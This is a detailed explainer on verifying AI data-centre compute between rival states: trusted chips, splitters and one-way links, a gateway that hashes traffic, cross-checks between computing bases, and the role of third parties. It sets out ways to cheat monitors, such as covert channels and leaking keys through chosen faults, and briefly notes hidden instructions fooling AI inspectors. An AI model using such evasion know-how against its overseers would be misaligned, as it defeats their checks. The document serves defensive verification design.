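Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each catch 60% of attacks, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, get past all three. But an attacker will look for a change that defeats several checks at once. A dopant Trojan is absent from the design, stays inactive during tests and is hard to see under a microscope, so the main protection against it is watching the chips being made.

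Ilhan and colleagues would also vary the level of assurance, applying the strictest checks to the chips where a successful attack would matter most. Testing a random sample to destruction is more practical when only a few chips need such strict checks. Suppose a monitored data centre has 10,000 AI chips but only 50 small chips that sign reports to the verifier. The parties could order 500 signing chips and destroy 450 in testing, which would give them a 90% chance of catching a single altered one. For the same assurance about the AI chips, they would have to buy 100,000 and destroy 90,000.

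Production is the hardest stage for an outsider to watch, because chipmakers guard their methods closely. Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral verification authorities could do the checking, and that privacy-preserving data sharing would let a manufacturer provide evidence without revealing trade secrets. Such an authority would need staff who understand leading-edge production well enough to notice sabotage, but most people with that knowledge probably work for the companies they would be checking.

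### Designing a device that both sides can accept

Rivals could design a chip from the start so that both can check it, rather than have an inspector look for faults in a chip that someone else designed.

One option is a slower chip that is easier to inspect. The parties could use an older manufacturing process with larger transistors, leave out every feature they don't need, and arrange the circuit so that it is easy to photograph, much as Sandia turned its circuit boards to suit X-rays. Inspectors could then check samples after production with more confidence. Such a chip could not run a leading AI model, but it might be fast enough to compare two hashes or sign a report, which is all that some parts of a verification system have to do.

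The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would attach a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In Ansari's description, the guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data passing in and out of the AI chip. It could prove to a verifier how much computation the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed rule. The rivals would have to agree on the guarantee processor and the enclosure, but could leave much of the AI chip unvetted. Rushby's censor follows the same principle, with a small trusted part controlling what a large untrusted part can send.

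Rival states that want to trust such a processor could start with an existing security chip and subject it to international review, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). But commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers, and their makers rush to release them. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems. Suspicious states may still suspect that someone planted subtle flaws at the design stage. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

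The states could instead design a new processor together. Each side would have to justify every choice to the other, so a strange constant or an unnecessary circuit would attract attention. Joint design would take longer. Aarne and Petrie think it may matter most for the enclosure, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography and engineers can't prove it correct in the same way.

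Chip designs have recently become easier to check. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small computing system, including a chip, built with AI agents in seven days. The chip design submitted for manufacture in August had 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells). Of these, 288 came from designs that a proof checker had verified, and AI agents wrote the code for the other 614. A guarantee processor would be far bigger, but the experiment suggests that two governments could produce and check a formally verified design much faster than they could have a few years ago. They would still have to check whether the factory made the chip they designed.

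Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. Aarne and Petrie expect that states could set up a basic version fairly quickly and reach very high assurance given enough time. That forecast depends on governments with advanced factories letting inspectors from a rival state or a neutral body watch production.

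FlexHEG is also a long way from use. Ansari classifies it as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Nobody has yet measured how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor. Ansari also describes an alternative design that replaces the central guarantee processor with up to 10,000 tiny security blocks scattered across the AI chip. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single enclosure would protect them.

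### Whether the effort is worth making

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya argues that dopant Trojans are very hard to detect, and that in three decades nuclear researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya also wants a verification system that can be deployed within weeks or months and works with existing AI hardware. The paper proposes that each side instead rely on its own processors and compare the results.

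The nuclear record is fairly strong evidence that building a device both sides trust is technically difficult, because researchers had a much easier task than checking AI workloads and still could not satisfy both parties. It is weaker evidence about what governments could achieve if they needed a shared device. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon. Research programmes developed the information barriers without a treaty that would use them, so no two rivals ever had to decide which remaining risks they would accept.

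Rivals that use separate processors still need some shared parts. Cankaya's design depends on optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures that both sides inspect. Aarne and Petrie consider a version of FlexHEG with one guarantee processor from each bloc, and find that the mechanism for comparing their outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. The practical disagreement is therefore about how complicated a shared part can be before rivals should give up on inspecting it.

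Cankaya's advice looks right for AI chips in any agreement that has to start within a few years. The chips already in data centres can't be redesigned, and nobody knows how to inspect a new one well enough to satisfy a hostile government. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about shared facilities, but even they think that regulation of data centre computations can't be verified today and that making it verifiable would take five years of serious effort.

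The case for continuing work on FlexHEG is that an agreement might last for decades, while data centres replace their chips much sooner. If work starts only after a treaty is signed, suitable chips might not be in wide use for another five and a half to eight years. Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last, because these mechanisms are easiest to introduce while only a few companies can make advanced chips. Governments could fund the slow work on FlexHEG now without making any near-term agreement depend on it.

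Small devices deserve a higher priority than Cankaya's rule gives them. The rule is aimed at general-purpose processors and AI chips, but Cankaya also advises each side in the same draft never to trust any information-processing chip made abroad, however simple. A slow chip that only compares hashes is much closer in complexity to Kowitt's 500 components than to an H100. The parties could design it together, make it with large transistors, order hundreds of copies and destroy most of them. For a few million dollars, hostile teams could try to get a Trojan past the inspectors, which would show whether such a chip can be trusted. Either government could run this test without waiting for a treaty.

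## How can each party use its own base and still accept one result?

Rivals that can't agree on one device can each bring their own. Both devices receive the same data and do the same calculation, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers match. Each party then relies only on its own trusted computing base and on a few shared parts, such as pieces of glass fibre, that are simple enough for both to inspect.

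Let x be the data, f the agreed calculation, and r_P and r_V the outputs of the prover's and the verifier's bases. The rule is to release a result r only if

r = r_P = r_V.

If either base works correctly, any result that gets out must equal f(x), so neither party has to know what is inside the other's machine. A verifier that trusts its own base knows that the result is correct. A prover that trusts its own base knows that the message contains only the agreed answer, because any extra information would have made the outputs differ.

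The rule works only if both bases receive the same data, neither has another way to send data out, and the calculation has exactly one correct answer, which is harder to arrange for AI models than for most programs. The parties also give up some reliability, because any disagreement stops the output. Either party can therefore block a result by making its own base give a wrong answer. Aircraft and spacecraft also compare the outputs of redundant computers, but usually so that they can keep operating when one fails.

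The most detailed plan for applying this to AI is Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published as a working paper in June 2026.

### Splitters, one-way links and relays

An optical splitter gives both parties the same data. It has no power supply and no logic, so it can't be programmed to favour one side. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to unplug and replace, so an inspector can choose one without warning and take it to a laboratory. Splitters may not work on the fastest links inside a data centre, which carry 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating this.

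A one-way link lets the verifier send questions into a room that holds the prover's secrets without getting anything back through the same cable. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The prover can also put splitters on the cable to watch for signals going the wrong way.

For the output cross-check, a splitter on the cable leaving the verifier's device gives the prover a copy of every message. The prover computes what each message should be and compares it with the copy. This catches extra bits, but the device could still hide information by slightly changing the light's wavelength or delaying some messages.

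The prover therefore adds a relay, which converts the light into electrical bits and sends them on with its own laser, either in batches or at random times. This removes anything hidden in the light or the timing, but the relay could alter the verifier's messages. Another splitter after the relay shows the verifier's device what the relay sent. The only parts of this cable that both parties have to trust are pieces of glass.

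The relay should hold each message until the prover's own processor has produced the same one. A typical hash is 256 bits long, so a malicious device could replace a single hash with a complete encryption key. If the prover checks its copy only after the message has left, it will catch the theft but can't undo it.

None of this stops a device from leaking data through a radio signal or its power cable, so both sides also have to trust the enclosure around the equipment, which is much harder to inspect than a splitter. Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter in the room where the verifier's machines handle the prover's secrets. That room might hold only three racks of servers, so it would be easier to shield than a whole data centre, but Cankaya lists supplying it with power securely as an unsolved problem.

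### Giving the heavy work to an untrusted machine

A base that a government designs and builds itself will probably be small and slow. But to check a reply from a large AI model, the verifier has to run the model again, which takes fast hardware that the verifier may have no reason to trust. Cankaya proposes splitting the job between a small trusted machine, the instructor, and a fast untrusted one, the executor.

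The instructor hides the claimed answer from the executor. Suppose the prover claims that a model produced certain activations, A, while writing a reply. Activations are intermediate numbers that the model computes to choose each word. The instructor sends the executor the model, the prompt and the reply, but not A. The executor returns A′, and the instructor accepts the claim only if A′ = A. If the instructor sent A, a tampered executor could return it without running the model. Without A, the executor has to run the model, because it has no realistic chance of guessing so many numbers.

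The instructor only has to move data, check signatures on code and compare bits, so it can be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the buyer sets after manufacture. FPGAs are also harder to sabotage in the factory, because the attacker doesn't know what circuit the buyer will load.

Withholding the expected answer from the executor is weaker protection if the prover has also tampered with the executor, because the prover supplies the prompt and settings and could encode the answer in them. The verifier can make this harder by repeating some of the work on a different maker's hardware.

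It also doesn't help much with yes-or-no questions. An executor judging whether conversations broke the rules can answer "no violation" every time and nearly always be right. The instructor would need to mix in test cases whose answers it already knows. If one case in 20 is a planted violation, an executor that always answers "no violation" has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one within 100 cases. The planted cases have to look real, though, or the executor could answer those correctly and cheat on the rest.

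### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) applies the cross-check to all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Its Secure Gateway Device sits between the data centre and the outside world, behind the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. The device hashes the contents of the traffic in groups of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover stores the contents, and the verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it.

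The prover could also hide information in the packets' headers, which contain addresses and other delivery details. The sender can freely choose the numbers in some header fields. A client that chooses between port 5000 and port 5001 can send one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway therefore includes an "active warden", a device that replaces these numbers as packets pass and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.

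The replacement numbers have to be random, because hackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. But a party that picked the random numbers could hide messages in them, so the two parties generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. The following example uses four bits.

1. Each party's device picks four random bits. Say the prover's device picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110.
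2. Each device sends the other a cryptographic commitment to its bits, with the usual long random number to prevent guessing.
3. When both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their bits and check them against the commitments.
4. Both devices combine the bits with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same: 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

To make the result 0000, the prover would have to pick the same bits as the verifier, 0110, but it must commit to its bits before it sees the verifier's. If either party's bits are random, all 16 results are equally likely whatever the other party picks. A party can still see the other's bits, refuse to reveal its own and blame a malfunction. If it did this often, it could discard the results it disliked, so the agreement needs a limit on such failures.

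The devices generate the numbers in bulk beforehand, and the warden uses them in strict order, so the protocol doesn't delay traffic. The table shows how each side can check the parts it doesn't trust.

| Part | Who relies on it | How it could cheat | How the other side can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number devices | Each party relies on its own | By choosing numbers that carry a message | The device must commit before it sees the other's number |
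| Active warden | Neither party has to | By using numbers other than the agreed ones | Both parties watch its output through splitters |
| Hash processor | The verifier | By sending stolen data in place of a hash | The prover computes the same hash |
| Relay for the hashes | The prover | By changing a hash on its way to the verifier | The hash processor sees a copy of the relay's output |

The prover also has to ensure that the verifier can't work out the traffic from the hashes. A hash hides its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. AI services often send a reply one token at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 different tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ inputs in a month, enough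 to recover any ordinary phrase of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

Larger groups also save storage. In the worst case, with one hash per token, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash per 100 packets would reduce that to 2 petabytes. The prover would also have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic, which would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. But with larger groups, the prover has to supply more data for each hash that the verifier challenges, and both bases have to check it.

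So far the gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Dedicated hardware could probably close this gap. Other engineers have built active wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second, and the hashing would use a small part of an FPGA costing about $4,000. But nobody has built the whole gateway in hardware or asked a hostile team to break it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

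Even if the gateway worked perfectly, a prover could run a forbidden calculation inside the data centre without the gateway recording it. The gateway is meant to make it hard to get the results out. Baker and colleagues note that taps further from the AI chips may be less useful because they capture less.

### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose a user asks an AI model in the monitored data centre to summarise a contract. In the steps below, which follow Cankaya's working paper, the relay holds messages until the prover has checked them.

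1. The request enters and the summary leaves through a tapped fibre. The prover could cheat by using a different cable. Guards, cameras and inspections of the wiring have to prevent this, because the tap can't hash traffic that never reaches it.
2. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and signs the hash. It could cheat the prover by sending out part of the contract instead. The prover's processor computes the same hash, and the relay blocks anything that doesn't match. The signature scheme should allow only one valid signature per message, since otherwise the processor could hide data in its choice of signature.
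3. The relay sends the hash to the verifier. The prover could alter it or hold it back. An altered hash would fail the signature check. To expose missing hashes, Cankaya suggests that the tap also sign a running summary of everything it has sent.
4. Each party stores the hash and records when it arrived. The prover also stores the traffic and writes a manifest that says which hashes cover which files. It could lie in the manifest or edit the summary later, but an edited summary would no longer match its hash.
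5. Weeks later, the verifier picks this hash at random and sends a challenge over the one-way link. If the verifier tried to use the link to get data out, the prover's splitters would show light travelling the wrong way.
6. The prover sends the stored traffic, the model's weights and the settings it used into a sealed auditing room in its own data centre. Splitters give every base the same copy. The prover could submit false data, so each base hashes the traffic and compares the result with the stored hash. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the prover has failed the challenge.
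7. Each base runs the model again with the declared settings. If the prover secretly used a different model, the new summary should differ from the recorded one. A technical fault or a wrong setting could also explain a difference, so the parties investigate before drawing a conclusion.
8. Each base judges whether the model was an approved one and whether the rules allowed this use. The verifier's base could try to send out a piece of the weights disguised as a verdict, but it would not match the verdict from the prover's base. The prover's base could deny a real violation. Nothing is then released, but the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.
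9. A matching verdict leaves through the relay, and a splitter shows it to both parties. If there is no problem, the message contains only the hashes that the verifier challenged. If there is a violation, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

An onlooker has good reason to believe a clean verdict from this process, because the verifier's own base must have returned it too. Accusations are harder to prove. A guilty prover can program its base to output "compliant" in every case, so a real violation will probably appear as a disagreement between the bases. The onlooker then has as much doubt as if the accusation had come from the verifier's own monitor, and the parties may need a third party's base to settle the matter.

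Disagreements can also leak secrets. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault by the verifier's device, but the device can leak more by choosing which audit to spoil. One fault placed among 1,000 audits can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so 26 such faults could reveal a 256-bit key. The parties therefore have to agree on a low limit for faults and investigate when one side's device exceeds it.

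As with sampling chips, the number of random challenges needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A verifier that makes 3,200 challenges has a 96% chance of exposing a prover that misreports one record in 1,000, but only a 0.3% chance if the prover misreports one in a million. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs could serve about 17 billion requests a day, so even at that lower rate the prover could hide about 17,000 forbidden requests a day.

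### Earlier systems that distrust their own parts

In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) used redundancy against attackers. They ran several versions of a program on the same input and stopped if their behaviour diverged. They built the versions so that an attack on one would fail on another. In one example, every memory address starts with 0 in the first version and with 1 in the second. An attack that relies on a particular address can work in only one version, and the other crashes before the program sends anything out. This defence works even if the attacker knows exactly how the versions differ. However, the versions all came from the same original program, so they shared its logical mistakes, and they ran on the same hardware.

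*SAFER PATH*, by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, extended the idea to hardware Trojans. Their system, developed at Australia's defence research organisation, breaks up instructions and data, runs copies of the program on several untrusted processors, and has them vote on the result. The security argument assumes that the processors are physically different. According to Cankaya, the prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it showed that the architecture could run but did not test the protection gained from using different processors.

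In TrustGuard, a system by Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues at Princeton University, a small device called the Sentry sits between an untrusted computer and the outside world and lets data out only after checking the computer's work. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic itself and uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has altered the memory. It can therefore leave out the complicated machinery that makes modern processors fast. Cankaya reports that an FPGA prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make formal verification realistic. The instructor has a similar job, but it compares results that another machine has recomputed.

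In 2016, Riad Wahby and colleagues proposed "verifiable ASICs", in which a fast chip from an untrusted factory has to prove mathematically to a slower, trusted chip that its results are correct. The trusted chip can check a proof without repeating the whole calculation. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) points out that this kind of hardware requires extra computation and doesn't guarantee that the untrusted chip will keep its data secret.

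Their own system, Myst, protects secrets by never storing a whole secret on one chip. They built a board with 120 smart-card chips, divided into groups. Each chip in a group holds one share of a private key, and the group can sign or decrypt only if all its chips take part. To create a key, the chips exchange hashes of their contributions before revealing them, as in the coin-flip protocol, so no chip can change its contribution after seeing the others. If at least one chip in the group is honest, the rest can't recover the key even by working together.

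This reduced speed very little. Signing took about half a second whether the group had one chip or ten, and decryption slowed by less than 1%. With 40 groups of three chips, the board could produce 77 signatures a second, or about 6.7 million a day. Cankaya's system would need roughly that rate if it signed a verdict for each of the millions of workloads it is meant to screen daily.

Rivals could use this method by splitting the key that signs audit verdicts between an American chip and a Chinese chip. Neither government could then forge a verdict alone, and stealing the share in one chip would not be enough to forge one. Either government could block a verdict by refusing to sign, but each can already block one under the cross-check. Myst only works for operations on keys, so it can't replay an AI model.

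These systems were designed for a single owner who distrusts the components. They work only if Cox's monitor, the Sentry and the person who sets up the Myst board can be trusted. Cankaya's plan is for two owners who distrust each other, so each owner can do the comparison, and splitters let both see what happened.

### Why the bases must not share a flaw

Mavroudis and colleagues give a formula for how much safety extra chips provide. If each of k suppliers has an independent probability p of delivering a compromised chip, then

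Pr[secure] = 1 − pᵏ.

If each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of providing a compromised chip, the chance that at least one chip is uncompromised is 99.9%. But this calculation fails if one event can compromise all the chips. The researchers warn that an error in the code or cryptographic settings loaded onto every chip would remove the guarantee, however many suppliers there were.

The same problem can defeat a cross-check between rivals. Suppose both bases use the same open-source library to read files, and the verifier's intelligence service has planted a bug in it. When a challenged file contains a certain pattern, the bug makes the base report "violation" if the next bit of the model's weights is 1 and "compliant" if it is 0. Both bases have the bug, so their verdicts match, and the relay lets through a result that leaks one bit of the weights to the verifier.

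A cheating prover controls its own base, so it only has to fool the verifier's to get forbidden work approved by both. It could do this through a flaw in the verifier's screening software, even if its own base doesn't have the same flaw. The prover's base therefore doesn't protect the verifier against a cheating prover, and the verifier should not count it as a second safeguard.

To get redundancy, the verifier would need more than one device that the prover doesn't control. Suppose the prover has a 5% chance of secretly compromising each of two such devices. If these chances are independent, the chance that it compromises both is 0.25%. If the two devices also contain the same network chip, and there is a 2% chance that the prover has a back door in it, the chance that both are compromised rises to about 2.2%, nearly nine times as high. Cankaya recommends at least three bases, one of them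 from a third party, with separate supply chains and little common code.

That much separation is hard to achieve. Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which teams that wrote the same program independently made some of the same mistakes. Replaying a model correctly is a specialised job, so engineers in rival countries might rely on the same manuals and copy the same errors. If the bases use the same AI model to judge whether a conversation broke the rules, a single instruction hidden in the conversation could make them all give the wrong answer.

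Requiring identical answers also makes the designs more alike. Two different chips may round numbers differently, and the easiest way to make them agree is to run the same software on both. Cankaya's preference for very short outputs helps, because two independently written programs are more likely to agree exactly on a verdict than on a long explanation. But the programs must still follow the same agreed rules, and if those rules count a forbidden kind of training as permitted, every base that applies them correctly will approve it.

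## What does a third party add, and where should it stand?

When the prover's and verifier's bases disagree, each side can blame the other's device, and outsiders can't tell which is right. A third base, from a supplier allied with neither side, can break the tie. If the prover's base returns "compliant" and the other two return "violation", suspicion falls on the prover.

Harack and colleagues suggest this arrangement for the devices that hash a data centre's network traffic. The prover, the verifier and a credible third party would each supply one, and any mismatch could automatically alert all three. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the idea to the sealed auditing room, where each of the three bases would be a small cluster of computers with its own air gap (no connection to any outside network).

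Random faults are easy to identify this way. If each base malfunctions in one audit in 10,000, and the malfunctions are independent, any given pair will make the same mistake at most once in 100 million audits. If one base's result differs from a result the others share, that base is almost certainly the one that malfunctioned.

Lies are harder to sort out. In the earlier example, the verifier's alarm raised an onlooker's suspicion of the prover only from 10% to 26%, because the verifier might have invented it. Suppose a third party with an equally accurate device also reports an alarm, and the onlooker thinks there is a 5% chance that it would back the verifier whatever its device showed. If the two parties decide independently whether to lie, the onlooker's suspicion should rise to 86%, or to only 52% if the third party is as likely to lie as the verifier (30%). If the third party is an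 ally that lies exactly when the verifier does, the figure is 24%, no better than with the verifier's alarm alone, despite the accuracy of the second device.

### How many bases have to agree

The parties also have to decide how many bases must give the same answer before a result is released. Cankaya wants all of them to agree. As with the cross-check between two bases, each party then needs to trust only its own base, but any party can block a result and signal one bit by doing so.

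Under a two-of-three rule, one broken or obstructive base can't block the results, but the prover's base can no longer stop a release by itself. The verifier and the third party could agree to send out part of the model's weights, and the prover's relay would have to let the message through. The prover and the third party could likewise release a clean verdict that the verifier's base had rejected.

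Suppose a prover is cheating, so its own base always returns "compliant", and it has an independent 5% chance of having compromised each of the other two bases. If only the verifier's base checks the prover, the prover gets a false clean verdict 5% of the time. If the third party's base must also return "compliant", the figure falls to the 0.25% calculated earlier. Under the two-of-three rule, the prover needs to have compromised only one of the other two bases, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A majority vote therefore leaves the verifier worse off than having no third party.

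An honest prover worries instead that a second outsider's machine now reads its secrets. If each outsider's computing base has an independent 5% chance of attempting a leak, adding the third party's base raises the chance of at least one attempt from 5% to 9.75%. These figures don't account for the room's shielding and cable checks, which a leak would still have to get past.

| Rule | Cheating prover gets a clean verdict | At least one foreign base tries to leak | Audits that stall if each base breaks down 1% of the time | Who can release a message that the prover's base rejects |
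|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bases, both must agree | 5% | 5% | 2.0% | Nobody |
| Three bases, all must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% | 3.0% | Nobody |
| Three bases, any two must agree | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.03% | The verifier and the third party together |

The parties could mix the rules by requiring all three bases to agree on a clean verdict but only two to release "violation". In every other case, the room would send out "no agreement". The prover could then not obtain a clean verdict by fooling one base, or suppress an accusation that the other two parties' bases support. Each audit has only three possible messages, so it can reveal at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. A verifier colluding with the third party would therefore need at least 162 audits to extract a 256-bit key. Many of those audits' verdicts would have to be false, and the prover's base would have a record of them.

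### Hosting a neutral data centre

A third party can also provide a data centre. Harack and colleagues propose using two, one belonging to the prover and one on neutral territory.

1. The prover trains or runs its models in its own data centre. Both sides have inspected the hardware and continue to monitor it, and they control every route by which data could enter or leave.
2. Equipment in this data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the data, code and results, and both sides keep copies. The commitments can come from TEEs or from devices on the network. Using both would give two records that rest on different roots of trust.
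3. When an audit is due, the prover sends the encrypted records to the neutral data centre. The verifier sends its secret tests there, also encrypted.
4. TEEs in the neutral data centre decrypt the records, check them against the commitments and run the tests.
5. Both sides receive the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the records.

The prover keeps control of its own hardware, and the verifier doesn't have to send its tests to a building the prover runs. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves the neutral centre unless both sides agree. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe the computers' memory if somebody attacks the centre.

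That right would let a prover destroy the records of an audit it was about to fail. The commitments would survive, so the verifier could demand the same records again, and the prover would look suspicious if it claimed a second emergency.

The host state could seize the building by force. Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting would give a country much diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries hosted centres. The threat of spying seems more serious, because some of the world's most valuable model weights would pass through machines on the host's territory. Harack and colleagues write that construction could begin immediately, but that parts of the security problem have no publicly known robust solution. A neutral site still depends on the chip vendor.

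Cankaya would rather put an auditing room inside each of the prover's data centres, so that secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But every room is another place that could leak. If each room has a 0.1% chance of a breach in a given year, a country with 200 of them has an 18% chance of at least one breach that year. Cankaya leaves open the choice between these rooms and a single shared centre, which might be easier to guard but where a breach could expose records from every site.

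In a domestic audit, a cloud company could be the host if it meets Imamura's test of neutrality by having no incentive to forge certificates for the developer or steal the developer's code.

### Holding a key

Encryption can give a third party influence over a model without giving it access to the weights. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which a newly trained model leaves the training cluster locked with two keys, one from the prover and one from the verifier, so neither can open it alone. A neutral data centre unlocks the model for testing. If the model passes, the verifier hands over its key so that the prover can use its own copy. The prover therefore can't deploy the model before the audit is finished.

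This gives the verifier leverage over the prover, because a large model is expensive to train and the verifier could withhold its key while raising one objection after another. Harack and colleagues see some benefit in the delay, since it gives the prover a reason to clear up inconsistencies quickly. They acknowledge that the prover might never recover the model if the agreement collapsed.

They mention that neutral parties could hold additional keys. But if every key is needed, each additional holder gains a veto, and losing one key locks the model permanently. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting a key so that, for example, any two of three holders can rebuild it. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a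 single point is compatible with every possible secret.

An ordinary two-of-three key split would be a bad choice here, because the verifier and the third party could open the prover's model without the prover's consent. It would be better to always require the prover's key, plus a key from either the verifier or the third party. The prover could then protect its secrets, and the third party could help it release a model that the verifier was unfairly holding back. The verifier would have to trust the third party not to help release a model that had failed.

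### Writing the test or judging the answer

A third party can write the test without access to the model's weights. Harack and colleagues recommend developing the verification equipment in the open while keeping at least some of the test content secret. But whoever writes a secret test could also use it to spy on the prover. For example, a question about whether a training run followed the rules could be written to reveal whether the prover uses a particular algorithm. The prover has less reason to fear this from an independent third party than from a rival government.

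For questions that may be too difficult for software to settle, Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors examine selected material in the neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgement. The signal could be as simple as a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, the assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues concede would be unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei offer a milder precedent, since they already let governments inspect sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms.

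| Third party's job | The prover must trust it to | The verifier must trust it to |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a base | build a machine that doesn't leak | build a machine that the prover can't fool |
| Hosting the audit | keep its own spies away from the machines | keep the prover away from the machines |
| Holding a key | release a model that has passed | withhold a model that has failed |
| Writing the test | ask only about compliance | keep the questions from the prover |
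| Judging hard cases | stay silent about what it has seen | report what it has seen honestly |

These jobs should go to different organisations where possible. If one organisation holds the keys and another hosts the machines, neither can steal readable files on its own until the machines decrypt them for an audit. At that point, a host with the right equipment could attack the chips. Of the five jobs, hosting therefore gives a dishonest third party the most opportunity to steal, and writing the test probably gives it the least.

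### Telling a fault from a cheat

Because a third trusted computing base shows which device differs from the others, the parties can give each device its own limit on faults, or fault budget. Cankaya doesn't say how large this budget should be.

Suppose an honest base goes wrong in one audit in 1,000. It will average ten faults in 10,000 audits, and a limit of 20 would create only a 0.2% risk of an undeserved investigation. A dishonest base could cause 20 faults deliberately, and its choice of which audits to spoil could carry about 205 bits, most of a 256-bit encryption key. To prevent this, the room could release the results in one batch and report only the number of failed audits to the verifier. A number between 0 and 20 carries about 4.4 bits. The list of spoiled audits would stay in the room for the third party to examine.

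A commenter on Cankaya's draft suspects that the prover would control the fault budget and how the system groups records, and could game both. A third party could set them instead.

Another commenter makes the more serious objection that a cheater doesn't have to avoid the checks if they produce many false alarms, because investigators will learn to ignore the alarms. Suppose an AI inspector screens a million workloads a day, wrongly flags 0.1% of the compliant ones and catches 90% of violations. If ten of the workloads are violations, it raises about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real, so an investigator who dismisses every alarm unread will be right about 99% of the time.

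A third party helps if its inspector makes different mistakes from the verifier's. If the two inspectors' errors are independent, investigators who act only when both raise an alarm will see about one false alarm and eight real ones a day. But AI inspectors will probably misjudge the same ambiguous conversations. If a tenth of the false alarms come from cases that mislead both, investigators will see about a hundred false alarms alongside the eight real ones. A third trusted computing base is therefore much better at exposing broken hardware than at correcting bad judgement.

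The objection is weaker if the cheating continues. If investigators pick 20 of the original 1,009 alarms at random each day and correctly determine whether each one is a real violation, they have a 16% chance of finding a violation on any given day and a more than 99% chance within a month. They would also have to investigate roughly 600 alarms a month, nearly all of them about innocent users. The commenter doubts that anyone could build a process that reliably determines whether an alarm is real, and that process remains one of the least developed parts of Cankaya's proposal.

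Cankaya wants investigations of an anomaly to disclose more at each stage until they can attribute it to error or malice, and cites the false assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that an auditor let the AI company correct factual errors and record the company's objections. If the two still disagree, an arbitrator can decide. They also recommend that an auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

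Combining these ideas with the human assessors gives a possible sequence for a disputed audit:

1. All three bases repeat the audit on spare hardware. Most random faults disappear at this stage, and outsiders learn only whether the disagreement persists.
2. The parties give every base an invented record with a known answer. This can expose a software error without revealing any secrets.
3. An assessor from the third party reads the real record inside the room and sends out one bit.
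4. Inspectors examine the data centre and its logs, and interview staff.
5. If the prover refuses any step or misses a deadline, the third party reports this as a finding against it.

The last step matters most when the prover is guilty, because without it the prover could blame malfunctions indefinitely. An honest prover also needs protection from a verifier that uses disputes to see more and more of its secrets. The third party should therefore decide when a dispute moves to the next stage.

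### Who could do the job

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of leading AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the results deserve.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months of queries to one system, plus some internal information | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
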